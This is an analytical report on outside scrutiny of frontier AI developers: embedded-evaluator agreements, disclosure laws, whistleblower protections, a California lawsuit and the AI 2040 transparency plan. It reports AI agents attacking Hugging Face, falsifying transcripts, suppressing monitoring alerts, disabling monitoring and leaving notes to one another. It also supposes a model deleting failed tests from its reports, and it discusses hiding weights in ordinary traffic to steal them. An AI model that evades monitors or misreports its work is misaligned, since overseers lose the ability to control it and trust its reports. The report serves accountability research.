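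Now suppose the assessor is from Transluce and OpenAI allows the conversation. Transluce finds the deletions in a transcript, so it has proof, but it can't publish because the model is internal. It can tell its contact at OpenAI the same day and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, go to executives and the committee. If it doesn't escalate, the committee will learn of the fault from the unredacted report, some time after the pilot ends in mid-January. If OpenAI later releases the model, the reason for barring publication will no longer apply, but by then the model may have finished working on its successor.

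Managers would therefore hear of the fault first, directors perhaps days or weeks later, and everyone else months later or never. This order makes sense for repairing the fault quickly, since a director can question executives and demand a fix. It fails if managers and directors both decide to tolerate the fault, because nobody outside would know enough to object. A committee that receives unredacted findings is still considerably better than one that hears only what executives choose to tell it.

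### Beside Anthropic's agreement with METR

News of the same fault at Anthropic would need fewer steps to reach the public. METR could hear about it from the engineer, look for the logs and publish its assessment with only limited redactions.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Promised as ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Chosen for each assessment; OpenAI rules on requests for more |
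| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo Research may speak freely only to approved staff |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, such as customers' data and some details of architecture | Confidential information for Apollo Research; any non-public information for Transluce |
| Veto on publication | None over METR's assessments | No Transluce results on internal-only models; Apollo Research needs attestation or independent proof for what staff say |
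| Payment | METR accepts none | Transluce accepts none; OpenAI covers its computing costs |

The table compares Anthropic's most generous agreement with OpenAI's pilots, which favors Anthropic. An evaluator at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels needs permission to publish, whereas Transluce has editorial control of its report within the limits OpenAI has set. A new evaluator might prefer OpenAI's terms to those at Anthropic's lowest level.

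METR's position is harder for OpenAI to explain. Anthropic says that it and new evaluators still need to get to know each other. OpenAI can't say the same of METR, because the two have already worked together on the Hugging Face investigation and a test of OpenAI's monitoring. METR's record of keeping secrets is the same at both companies, so the difference in scope must come mostly from what each developer is willing to show.

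The freedom to publish has already had some effect. According to NPR, METR's recent report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development has raised concern about how close the leading companies are to letting AI build its successors. Some people in the field have called for new regulation in response. If Transluce found something comparable about a model OpenAI was using only internally, its agreement with OpenAI would keep the finding from the people now calling for regulation.

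### "Employee-like access"

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to the employee-like access Altman endorsed in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees in any real sense, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. She asked people to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could talk only to approved colleagues.

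Formal safety documents usually record what a company decided, while its Slack messages may show who disagreed, which tests people reran after a bad result, and what worried them just before a launch. An assessor who can't read the messages has to guess which questions to ask. Companies have reasons to protect these conversations, since staff also use Slack to discuss customers, colleagues and unannounced products. OpenAI could have let assessors search selected channels on safety and training, which would have exposed much less.

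Seven weeks before the pilot, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that useful outside testing requires the same access an employee has. It pointed out that testing the finished model could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The pilot addresses this by letting Apollo Research study training and internal use. But Apollo Research's scoped access and approved contacts are well short of what an employee has, and OpenAI can withhold evidence from it on broad grounds.

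OpenAI responds that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expects to "deepen these relationships over time" and will share what it learns. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to obtain company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

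The lack of an official standard doesn't explain the restrictions very well. Evaluators had published their *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* two months earlier, and Anthropic had since shown that a developer could accept something close to them. OpenAI could have adopted those conditions provisionally. OpenAI's promise of deeper access has more substance, because it has publicly said it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027. If that assessment starts on time and Transluce can say what it finds about internal models, the critics will have less to complain about.

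OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots may well satisfy the accord. He is more worried that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's stronger pledge, which suggests to him that the company is retreating from that pledge. He still welcomes the pilots because credible organisations are doing useful work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow.

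### The October dismissals

The harshest criticism of the programme comes from Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed them at the start of October, two days after its president signed the White House accord. Mowshowitz writes that all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The fullest account of the dispute from their supporters is *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch (2026), written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but they report both sides' explanations.

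OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to Koch and his co-authors, it later repeated the accusation in public without offering further evidence. The researchers dispute it, and wrote in a joint letter that they did not believe they had dealt with outside parties beyond what their jobs required.

Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with executives and the board on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to people. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an OpenAI IT error had left accessible to her, and reported it within minutes.

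The public evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for helping evaluators. Balesni's account supports that explanation in his own case, if he accurately recalls what he was told. Korbak dealt with evaluators in his role, but that doesn't show he was dismissed for it. Wang's account concerns an internal email and doesn't involve evaluators. The evidence also doesn't show what information OpenAI had in mind, who received it, or whether the company dismissed all three for the same reason.

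Both sides could also be partly right. An employee whose job is to help an evaluator might in good faith share a document that a manager later decides was off limits. OpenAI could clear up some of this by publishing the procedure it believes the three broke, without revealing the information itself. Other employees now know only that OpenAI dismissed someone whose work included talking to an assessor, and they would learn from the procedure what they may tell one.

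When OpenAI announced the November programme, the three argued that its structure would make it easy for the company to hide what it wanted. Balesni wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and he says nobody had a good answer. The three had just lost their jobs and had reason to think badly of OpenAI, but Transluce's own description of its terms supports their view that the access falls short of the promise.

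### What employees know that the files leave out

An auditor who reads only documents has to know which ones to ask for. An engineer can tell her, for example, that the important test was an earlier one that the team stopped running in March, and that the person who objected has since moved to another project. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". During the Hugging Face investigation, an OpenAI researcher offered a possible reason for the agents' readiness to cooperate, which gave the next investigation a starting point.

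Employees may also be the first people able to warn anyone. Koch et al. note that OpenAI kept at least one further incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Somebody inside the company presumably knew throughout, and an assessor with good contacts among the staff might have heard of it within days.

This is why it matters who approves the contacts. Suppose that 500 employees work on a set of models, ten of them know of a serious fault, and OpenAI approves 25 of the 500 to speak to assessors. A random choice of 25 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. The chance is probably lower if managers prefer people who are discreet or who think well of the company. An assessor can ask to add someone to the list only if she knows whom to ask for.

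OpenAI's past treatment of departing employees makes its staff's caution understandable. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage Willison reproduces, described an exit agreement that forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that, after this became public, Altman said OpenAI had removed the clauses in May 2024 and that he wanted employees to be able to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so.

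OpenAI had also dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for alleged leaking. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's claim that the accusation came from a search through all of his communications, and that his conversations with outsiders were normal practice at the company. Aschenbrenner said that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed that such conversations were normal. Mowshowitz had seen no denial, and thought that if the account was true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext. Balesni's account two years later is strikingly similar, but both accounts come from the people who were dismissed.

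In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that while governments lacked effective oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements often let them complain only to the company that might be at fault. They asked companies not to punish criticism about risks or retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They also asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with the right expertise.

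An embedded assessor could be that independent organisation, since it has the expertise to judge a technical warning and is already on site. But under Apollo Research's terms, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with an engineer who isn't on the approved list, so that engineer can't stay anonymous. OpenAI could let any employee speak to any assessor in confidence while keeping its existing limits on what the assessor publishes. The assessor would then learn what to investigate, and OpenAI would have no more reason to fear that the report would reveal its secrets.

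## What laws and governments require to be shown, and to whom

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and could have chosen none. A law can remove that choice by requiring developers to disclose information, naming who receives it and penalizing refusal. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law that does some of this for frontier developers. In general, the public gets a company's plans and summaries, and anything more specific goes to a government office that keeps it confidential.

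### Four laws side by side

California was the first American state to pass such a law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing SB 53 in September 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three in force.

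The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice details how developers can meet them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework; a report on each released model, with summaries of risk assessments | Same as California | Safety framework; a report on each released model | Summary of training data; under the code, shortened safety documents where needed |
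| Sent to an authority | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use; incident reports | Same, plus a statement of who owns the company | Incident reports; a disclosure statement | Technical documents on request; under the code, the full safety framework and model reports |
| Independent auditor | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | The code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
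| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Models used only internally | In the framework and the summaries for the state | Same as California | In the framework | Mostly outside the Act |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

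California and New York impose their strictest duties on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The EU's strictest duties start at 10^25 operations. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, summarizes the Illinois deadlines and fines.

### What the public gets

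SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also be of a kind the statute lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

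When the company releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. If it used no outside evaluators, it can meet this last requirement by saying so.

The company must follow its own framework, which gives outsiders a definite standard to hold it to. In February 2026, weeks after California's law took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI rejected the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can sue over such a violation, so the watchdog could only publicize its complaint. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, because it is harder to prove that a developer broke a commitment to "appropriate testing" than a commitment to 500 hours of testing.

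A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the original for five years. New York's rule has almost the same wording. Under both laws the company explains its own redactions, whereas METR's agreement with Anthropic lets someone who has read the redacted text say whether removing it was justified.

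An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have let New York's attorney general read the unredacted safety plan. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that under the final version, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives developers' reports instead. The five-year rule still has some value, because investigators who later demand the unredacted plan could discover whether a company had labeled something embarrassing a "trade secret" to hide it.

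Some developers object to any compulsory publication. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, AB 2013, which requires companies to publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The argument is strongest against rules that make a company publish its methods or data. It is weaker against SB 53, which mainly requires safety plans and test results and lets companies redact trade secrets. It would also be weaker against a rule that required companies to give the same information to a regulator in confidence.

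### What only the state gets

Information about models that a developer uses only internally mostly takes this confidential route. In California, developers send quarterly summaries of the risk from such use to the Office of Emergency Services, and they can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, that state's office has to agree to the change, so a company can't move to yearly summaries on its own.

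Both states exempt these summaries from their public records laws, and both restrict which officials may read them. A journalist therefore can't obtain a summary through a records request, and a university researcher can't compare it with the company's public statements. Legislators created the exemption because the reports might contain information that could endanger public safety. Some passages probably do, but the exemption covers the whole report.

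California's emergency office must publish a yearly report on incidents starting in January 2027, and New York must publish one starting in January 2028. Both reports must combine the information and leave out names. As with METR's pooled report, readers may learn that three serious incidents happened without learning whether all three happened at one company.

The European Commission can demand a developer's documents, ask for access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model intended for the European market will pass the EU's computing threshold, which can be well before release. California's law covers a developer once it begins a large enough training run, but doesn't require it to tell anyone that the run has begun.

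The EU's duties mostly apply once a company puts a model on the market. The AI Act largely excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal work and that isn't essential to any product or service it sells. California gets at least a summary about such models, although the EU has stronger powers over those on sale.

### The attack that nobody had to report

On the reading given by Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face attack did not trigger SB 53's duty to report incidents. This is surprising for a law about catastrophic risk from AI, and the reason lies in its definition of a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

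- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

As far as anyone knows, the attack injured nobody, and it did far less than $1 billion of damage. That leaves the fourth kind, which excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it.

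Goyal and colleagues describe the law as covering only behavior outside an evaluation, but the exception seems to apply only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so one could argue that the exception does not apply. METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, but a lawyer would still have to show that the agents did this to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and that it demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the incident must be reported, and the developer decides first. Members of the public may also file reports, but they would have to know about the incident.

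Oddly, the definition's first category also wouldn't apply if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model but had not yet hurt anyone with them.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, while California gives them 15 days. Faster reports help anyone who has to respond, but both states cover the same four categories of incident, so New York won't learn of any that California would miss. The European code covers more categories, including serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of a model's weights, whether or not anybody was hurt. Companies have five days to report such a breach. Regulators would probably learn more if the states added a category like this than if they shortened their deadlines again.

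### Who has to let an auditor in

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law and whether its internal controls are enough to keep it compliant. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Auditors need technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has detailed rules on conflicts of interest and publishing the auditor's report.

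Such an audit could catch a company that skipped a test its framework required. It would be less useful against a company whose framework required too few tests, because the auditor mainly checks compliance. Brundage and colleagues' plan would also apply outside standards.

The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but AI auditors have little beyond AEF-1, which is new and voluntary. Companies and their auditors therefore have about a year to influence what the law will mean in practice.

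The developer hires the auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act tried to reduce in financial auditing. California has considered SB 813, on independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, on a registry of AI auditors. A registry would make it easier to check an auditor's background, but it wouldn't by itself require developers to hire an auditor.

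### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill would go further than Illinois. It began as part of a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft required large developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give the auditor full access to records, staff and systems. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that CAISI, the federal office that tested GLM-5.2, would certify the auditors.

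The draft also set much larger fines, of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that spent 30 days refusing to show an auditor its records could owe $30 million, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million.

In return, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI models. This ban would last three years unless Congress extended it. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Critics replied that this might be hard to distinguish from abolishing them. The federal audit and transparency rules would also expire after three years. If Congress passed the draft in 2027 and did nothing more, the federal audits would lapse in about 2030, and Illinois might never have begun its own audits.

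The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The audit rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, which would also make developers publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks and report incidents. In September, the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the separate bills could be recombined in time for a floor vote in December. None of the related bills that had cleared another committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September. The FRONTIER Act is therefore still a proposal, and developers are not legally required to follow it.

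### Reports at release or at fixed intervals

Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a report on a model before or at its release. This timing is convenient because companies already test models and write system cards then. But it means the public gets no report on a model that a company never releases, however long its staff use it.

Requiring a report before each release may also make the reports worse. Companies are usually in a hurry to release a model, so the people writing the report are under pressure to finish on time. A safety team that needs another week to understand a strange result has to ask for a delay that could lose the company customers. It could take that week more easily if the report were due at the end of the quarter.

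For these reasons, some people propose reports at fixed intervals, such as every three months. Suppose a company starts using a model internally on January 10 and releases it on July 10. Under a release rule, outsiders wait 181 days for the report. Under a quarterly rule with a deadline of March 31, they wait 80. If the company keeps the model for its own research, outsiders still wait 80 days under the quarterly rule instead of indefinitely.

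A third possibility is to require the report before staff may use the model. This seems safest because the report would come before most of the danger, but it would bring back the rush while the company is still changing the model every few days. Companies would also strongly resist publishing details of unannounced products. Adding requirements before release makes it more tempting to keep a model private, so a badly designed disclosure rule could encourage the secret development it was meant to expose.

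Quarterly reports are weak evidence about the next model because they describe the last one. In Mozilla's figures, the length of task that models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(3/5.5), or about 1.46, in three months. The model in use just before a report is due might therefore handle tasks about 46% longer than those described in the last report. A company could allow for this by keeping safeguards strong enough for a somewhat better model than the one it has. But if AI began to speed up its own development and the length of task doubled every month, it would grow eightfold in three months. No reasonable safety margin would cover that, so the reports would have to come much more often.

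One compromise would require early disclosure only for models that are far more capable than anything on sale and that the company has used internally for longer than a set period. The company could delay publication by a few months to protect its plans. Few models would qualify, so the burden would be small. But someone would have to decide what counts as "far more capable", and the company would have both the best information and the strongest motive to say that its model fell just short.

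California and New York have in effect adopted both triggers, requiring a public report when a model is released and a summary of internal use every quarter. People still dispute whether part of the quarterly summary should also be public. A short public version, stating only whether the company is using a model much more capable than those it sells, would reveal little that rivals could copy, though it might still make the race between developers closer, as Bostrom feared.

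### What an employee may report

Since no California official can check a company's summary against its files, the state depends heavily on employees to report when a summary is wrong. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's disclosure rules. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, and no contract can take away this right.

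California's SB 53 also requires a large developer to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. The developer doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Davis Wright Tremaine says a similar channel in the Illinois law goes beyond California's approach, but SB 53 already requires one. According to the firm, New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

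The rules for lawsuits favor the employee. If a company dismisses an employee after she makes a report, she has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge asked to block the dismissal while the lawsuit is pending must consider whether the dismissal would scare others out of speaking up.

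These protections cover only a "covered employee", meaning one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer in the earlier example, who noticed a model deleting failed tests from its reports, works on training and might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a violation of law to the authorities. It would help her less if she reported something dangerous but legal, and much dangerous conduct would be legal because there are so few binding safety rules.

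SB 53's list of people who may receive a protected report also leaves out journalists, the public and outside evaluators. Balesni says he lost OpenAI's trust for talking too much to outside safety organisations. Even if his account is correct, the list does not cover such conversations. Adding embedded evaluators would be a small change to the statute, and it would let an employee take a technical worry to someone able to judge it. An official in the attorney general's office may have to find an expert first.

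### When the government keeps its rules secret

Federal officials have also been testing AI models by agreement with the companies. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. At the same time, the White House was considering having intelligence and cybersecurity officials oversee reviews of new models before release.

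By August there was a voluntary framework for such reviews. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that officials had met with a handful of firms to brief them on it and had told them the government would not publish it. The officials also said they would hold a public event to promote it later that month. Firms outside the meeting were supposed to volunteer for a review whose terms they couldn't read.

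There are good reasons to keep some government testing secret. To judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct, a tester may need classified knowledge of how the weapons work, and publishing the test questions and correct answers would help anyone trying to build one. A company may also be more open with officials than with the public. It can give them a version of the model without safeguards, or admit that a safeguard fails one time in five, if it trusts that criminals and competitors won't find out.

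These are reasons to keep test content and some results secret, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the rules. A government could publish which models qualify for review, how long the review takes, which risks it covers and what happens if a model fails, without revealing classified information. If it doesn't, outsiders can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike or favored one whose chief executive was friendly with the president. A company that believed its review was unfair would also have no published standard to appeal to.

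People with very different politics have made this objection. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Hatheway, who wants more oversight than the administration offers, objects that reviewers from the intelligence agencies, advised by the industry, would not be independent. She proposes a network of university and nonprofit laboratories that would have their own computing power and publish their methods and results. These laboratories couldn't do the classified work, but they could repeat much of the rest. A large disagreement with the government's unpublished finding would at least show that one side had made a mistake.

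The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, is a public, one-page document that calls for companies to arrange outside evaluation without specifying how. It sets no minimum for what evaluators see or what they may publish. OpenAI could therefore cite the accord in support of pilots that its critics thought far too narrow, and it would be hard to show that the company was wrong.

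### What a court might find out

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His case rests on older and broader law than SB 53. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and fraudulent business practices. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth before safety.

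In a lawsuit, the state can ask about matters that METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine, including how good OpenAI's safeguards were, because the company doesn't choose the questions. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and question managers under oath, and a judge can punish the company for refusing. The messages could show who knew in June that agents were leaving one another notes, and what those people decided to do about it.

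No court has yet tested the accusations in this case, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) points out. The public evidence for the main claims varies a good deal.

| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI admits it; METR and Redwood confirmed it |
| Agents used inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring | The state says OpenAI itself reported this in October |
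| OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI has admitted it but hasn't answered detailed questions |
| OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment flawed | Allegation |
| OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive | Allegation |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Allegation; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

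The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also cites its strengthened safeguards and the technical and independent reports that followed the attack. Similar problems at other labs may make OpenAI look less unusual, but they don't rebut the claim that it misled people about its own controls.

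The accusation of obstruction is the most relevant to the choice between audits and legal compulsion. Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. The complaint says the company replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If that is accurate, OpenAI gave him much less than it had given METR and Redwood, who read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. This isn't very surprising, because Bonta could take OpenAI's profits, whereas METR could embarrass it, and lawyers would tell a company to be careful with someone who may be about to sue.

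The state can use a published audit as evidence against the developer, and a developer that expects this may invite fewer investigators next time or limit them to questions less likely to produce damaging findings. A law requiring audits would reduce this problem, since a developer couldn't protect itself by not holding one.

Courts have other drawbacks as investigators. A case like this can take years, while the models at issue may be out of date within months. Judges often let companies keep trade secrets sealed, and a settlement could end the case before the public sees much evidence. The state's lawyers need to prove that OpenAI broke the law, which they can do without finding out how training taught the agents to cooperate.

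The penalties are modest compared with OpenAI's spending. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, though other ways of counting could produce a far higher figure. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices, and it wants a court order requiring monitoring and secure test environments. Such an order could matter more than the money, because a judge can make OpenAI fix problems and none of the outside assessors working inside the company can.

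## Publishing nearly all AI research: the AI 2040 proposal

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues proposed giving almost everyone access similar to what assessors, state officials and the lawyers in a lawsuit get because somebody chose them or a law named them. The proposal appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario of how governments could handle AI over the next 14 years. *AI 2040* recommends the course it describes, called Plan A, as "the least bad plan we currently know of". Frontier developers would publish nearly all their research, including code, experiments and the written reasoning of their agents. They would keep the weights secret, along with much of the training data. Kokotajlo's 2025 essay asked for much less, since it left developers free to keep their algorithms secret.

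### An agreement between two rivals

Plan A depends on the United States and China agreeing to slow AI development and being able to check on each other. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text but isn't one of its named authors, explains the arrangement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and then move the chips to data centres that both could inspect. Plan A estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. If the deal failed, each country could also destroy the other's AI chips, but would lose its own by doing so.

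Developers would keep training better models under a rising limit, then pause in the mid-2030s, when the models are about as capable as the most gifted humans. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

No such agreement exists, and the case for publication would be much weaker without one. If only one company published its methods, its rivals could use them while keeping their own secret.

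### Four options

AI 2040 sets three conditions for any version of the plan. Both governments must be able to see how the chips are used, the weights must be safe from the most capable foreign spies, and the public must still be able to use frontier models. The proposal compares four options.

| Option | Who sees code and experiments | Who sees agents' reasoning | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
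| Total research transparency | Everyone | Everyone, on request | No human can view them, and they stay inside secure data centres |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a security boundary; outsiders get reports, perhaps redacted | The same people | They leave the research site only for the data centres that serve customers |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on site and can't send messages out | The same people | As under filtered transparency |
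| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, as there is no such research | Nobody | Developers train no new frontier models |

Filtered transparency is the option closest to the embedded evaluations of 2026, but the auditors would work for the American and Chinese governments. Researchers could go home at night and would take their knowledge of the work with them.

Algorithmic security would prevent leaks by keeping researchers on site, because a training method can be short enough to memorize and bag searches wouldn't catch it. But if the auditors can't send messages out either, their governments have to trust whatever the auditors decide.

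The ban resembles a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, MIRI's version would require tracking chip shipments, gathering computing power in a few registered data centres and inspecting them. Inspectors would need to know that nobody was training a large model, but they wouldn't need to read anyone's code.

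### How total transparency would work

AI 2040 favors total research transparency most. This plan would separate data centres into two types, both still owned and run by the companies. Inference data centres would run approved models for customers. Anyone could send in a request, but only verified model outputs could leave. Companies would train models and run experiments in research data centres, where American and Chinese monitoring devices would make sure the companies logged everything they did.

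The logs and files at a research site would go into three databases:

- an opaque one, which holds the weights, the models' internal activations, some datasets and some training settings, and which no human can read directly, even at the company;
- an internal one, which holds everything else, including code, prompts and chains of thought, and which people on site can read;
- a public one, which records everything that enters or leaves the site and is free to all.

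Anyone could ask for a file from the internal database, and once the file left the site, it would be in the public database. People could also pay for computing time to run experiments on the latest models, including those still in training.

Under the proposal, a university researcher who suspected that a change in training had taught a model to hide its cheating could request transcripts from before and after the change and run tests on checkpoints from both periods. Investigators from METR and Redwood could do neither with the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. The researcher's results would be public as soon as they left the site, so the developer or a colleague in another country could check them for mistakes.

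### What a megabyte a second protects

Everything released to the public would pass through a connection limited to about one megabyte per second, and people would bid for space on it. The limit is mainly meant to prevent theft of the model weights. At that speed, a terabyte would take about 11.6 days to transfer.

This is slow, but not slow enough to protect a model of today's size. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, its weights would take less than eight days to steal. In 20 years, a thief could copy about 630 terabytes at this speed, more than 900 times the size of DeepSeek V3, so Alexander's claim that stealing the weights over the network "would take decades" is true only for models at least about that large. Models in the 2030s may be that big, though a thief could also compress their weights.

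The public record probably protects the weights better than the limit on transfer speed does. Because everyone could see what left the site, a thief would have to hide the weights in small pieces inside ordinary files. If the hidden pieces made up 1% of the traffic, smuggling out one terabyte would take a little over three years.

Nobody knows whether 1% is realistic. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that AI 2040 concedes in a footnote that a cheat could use hidden messages to do forbidden research through the monitored channels. For chips, the proposal sets a target of 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the computing power. The commenter would like a similar figure for how much information someone could hide.

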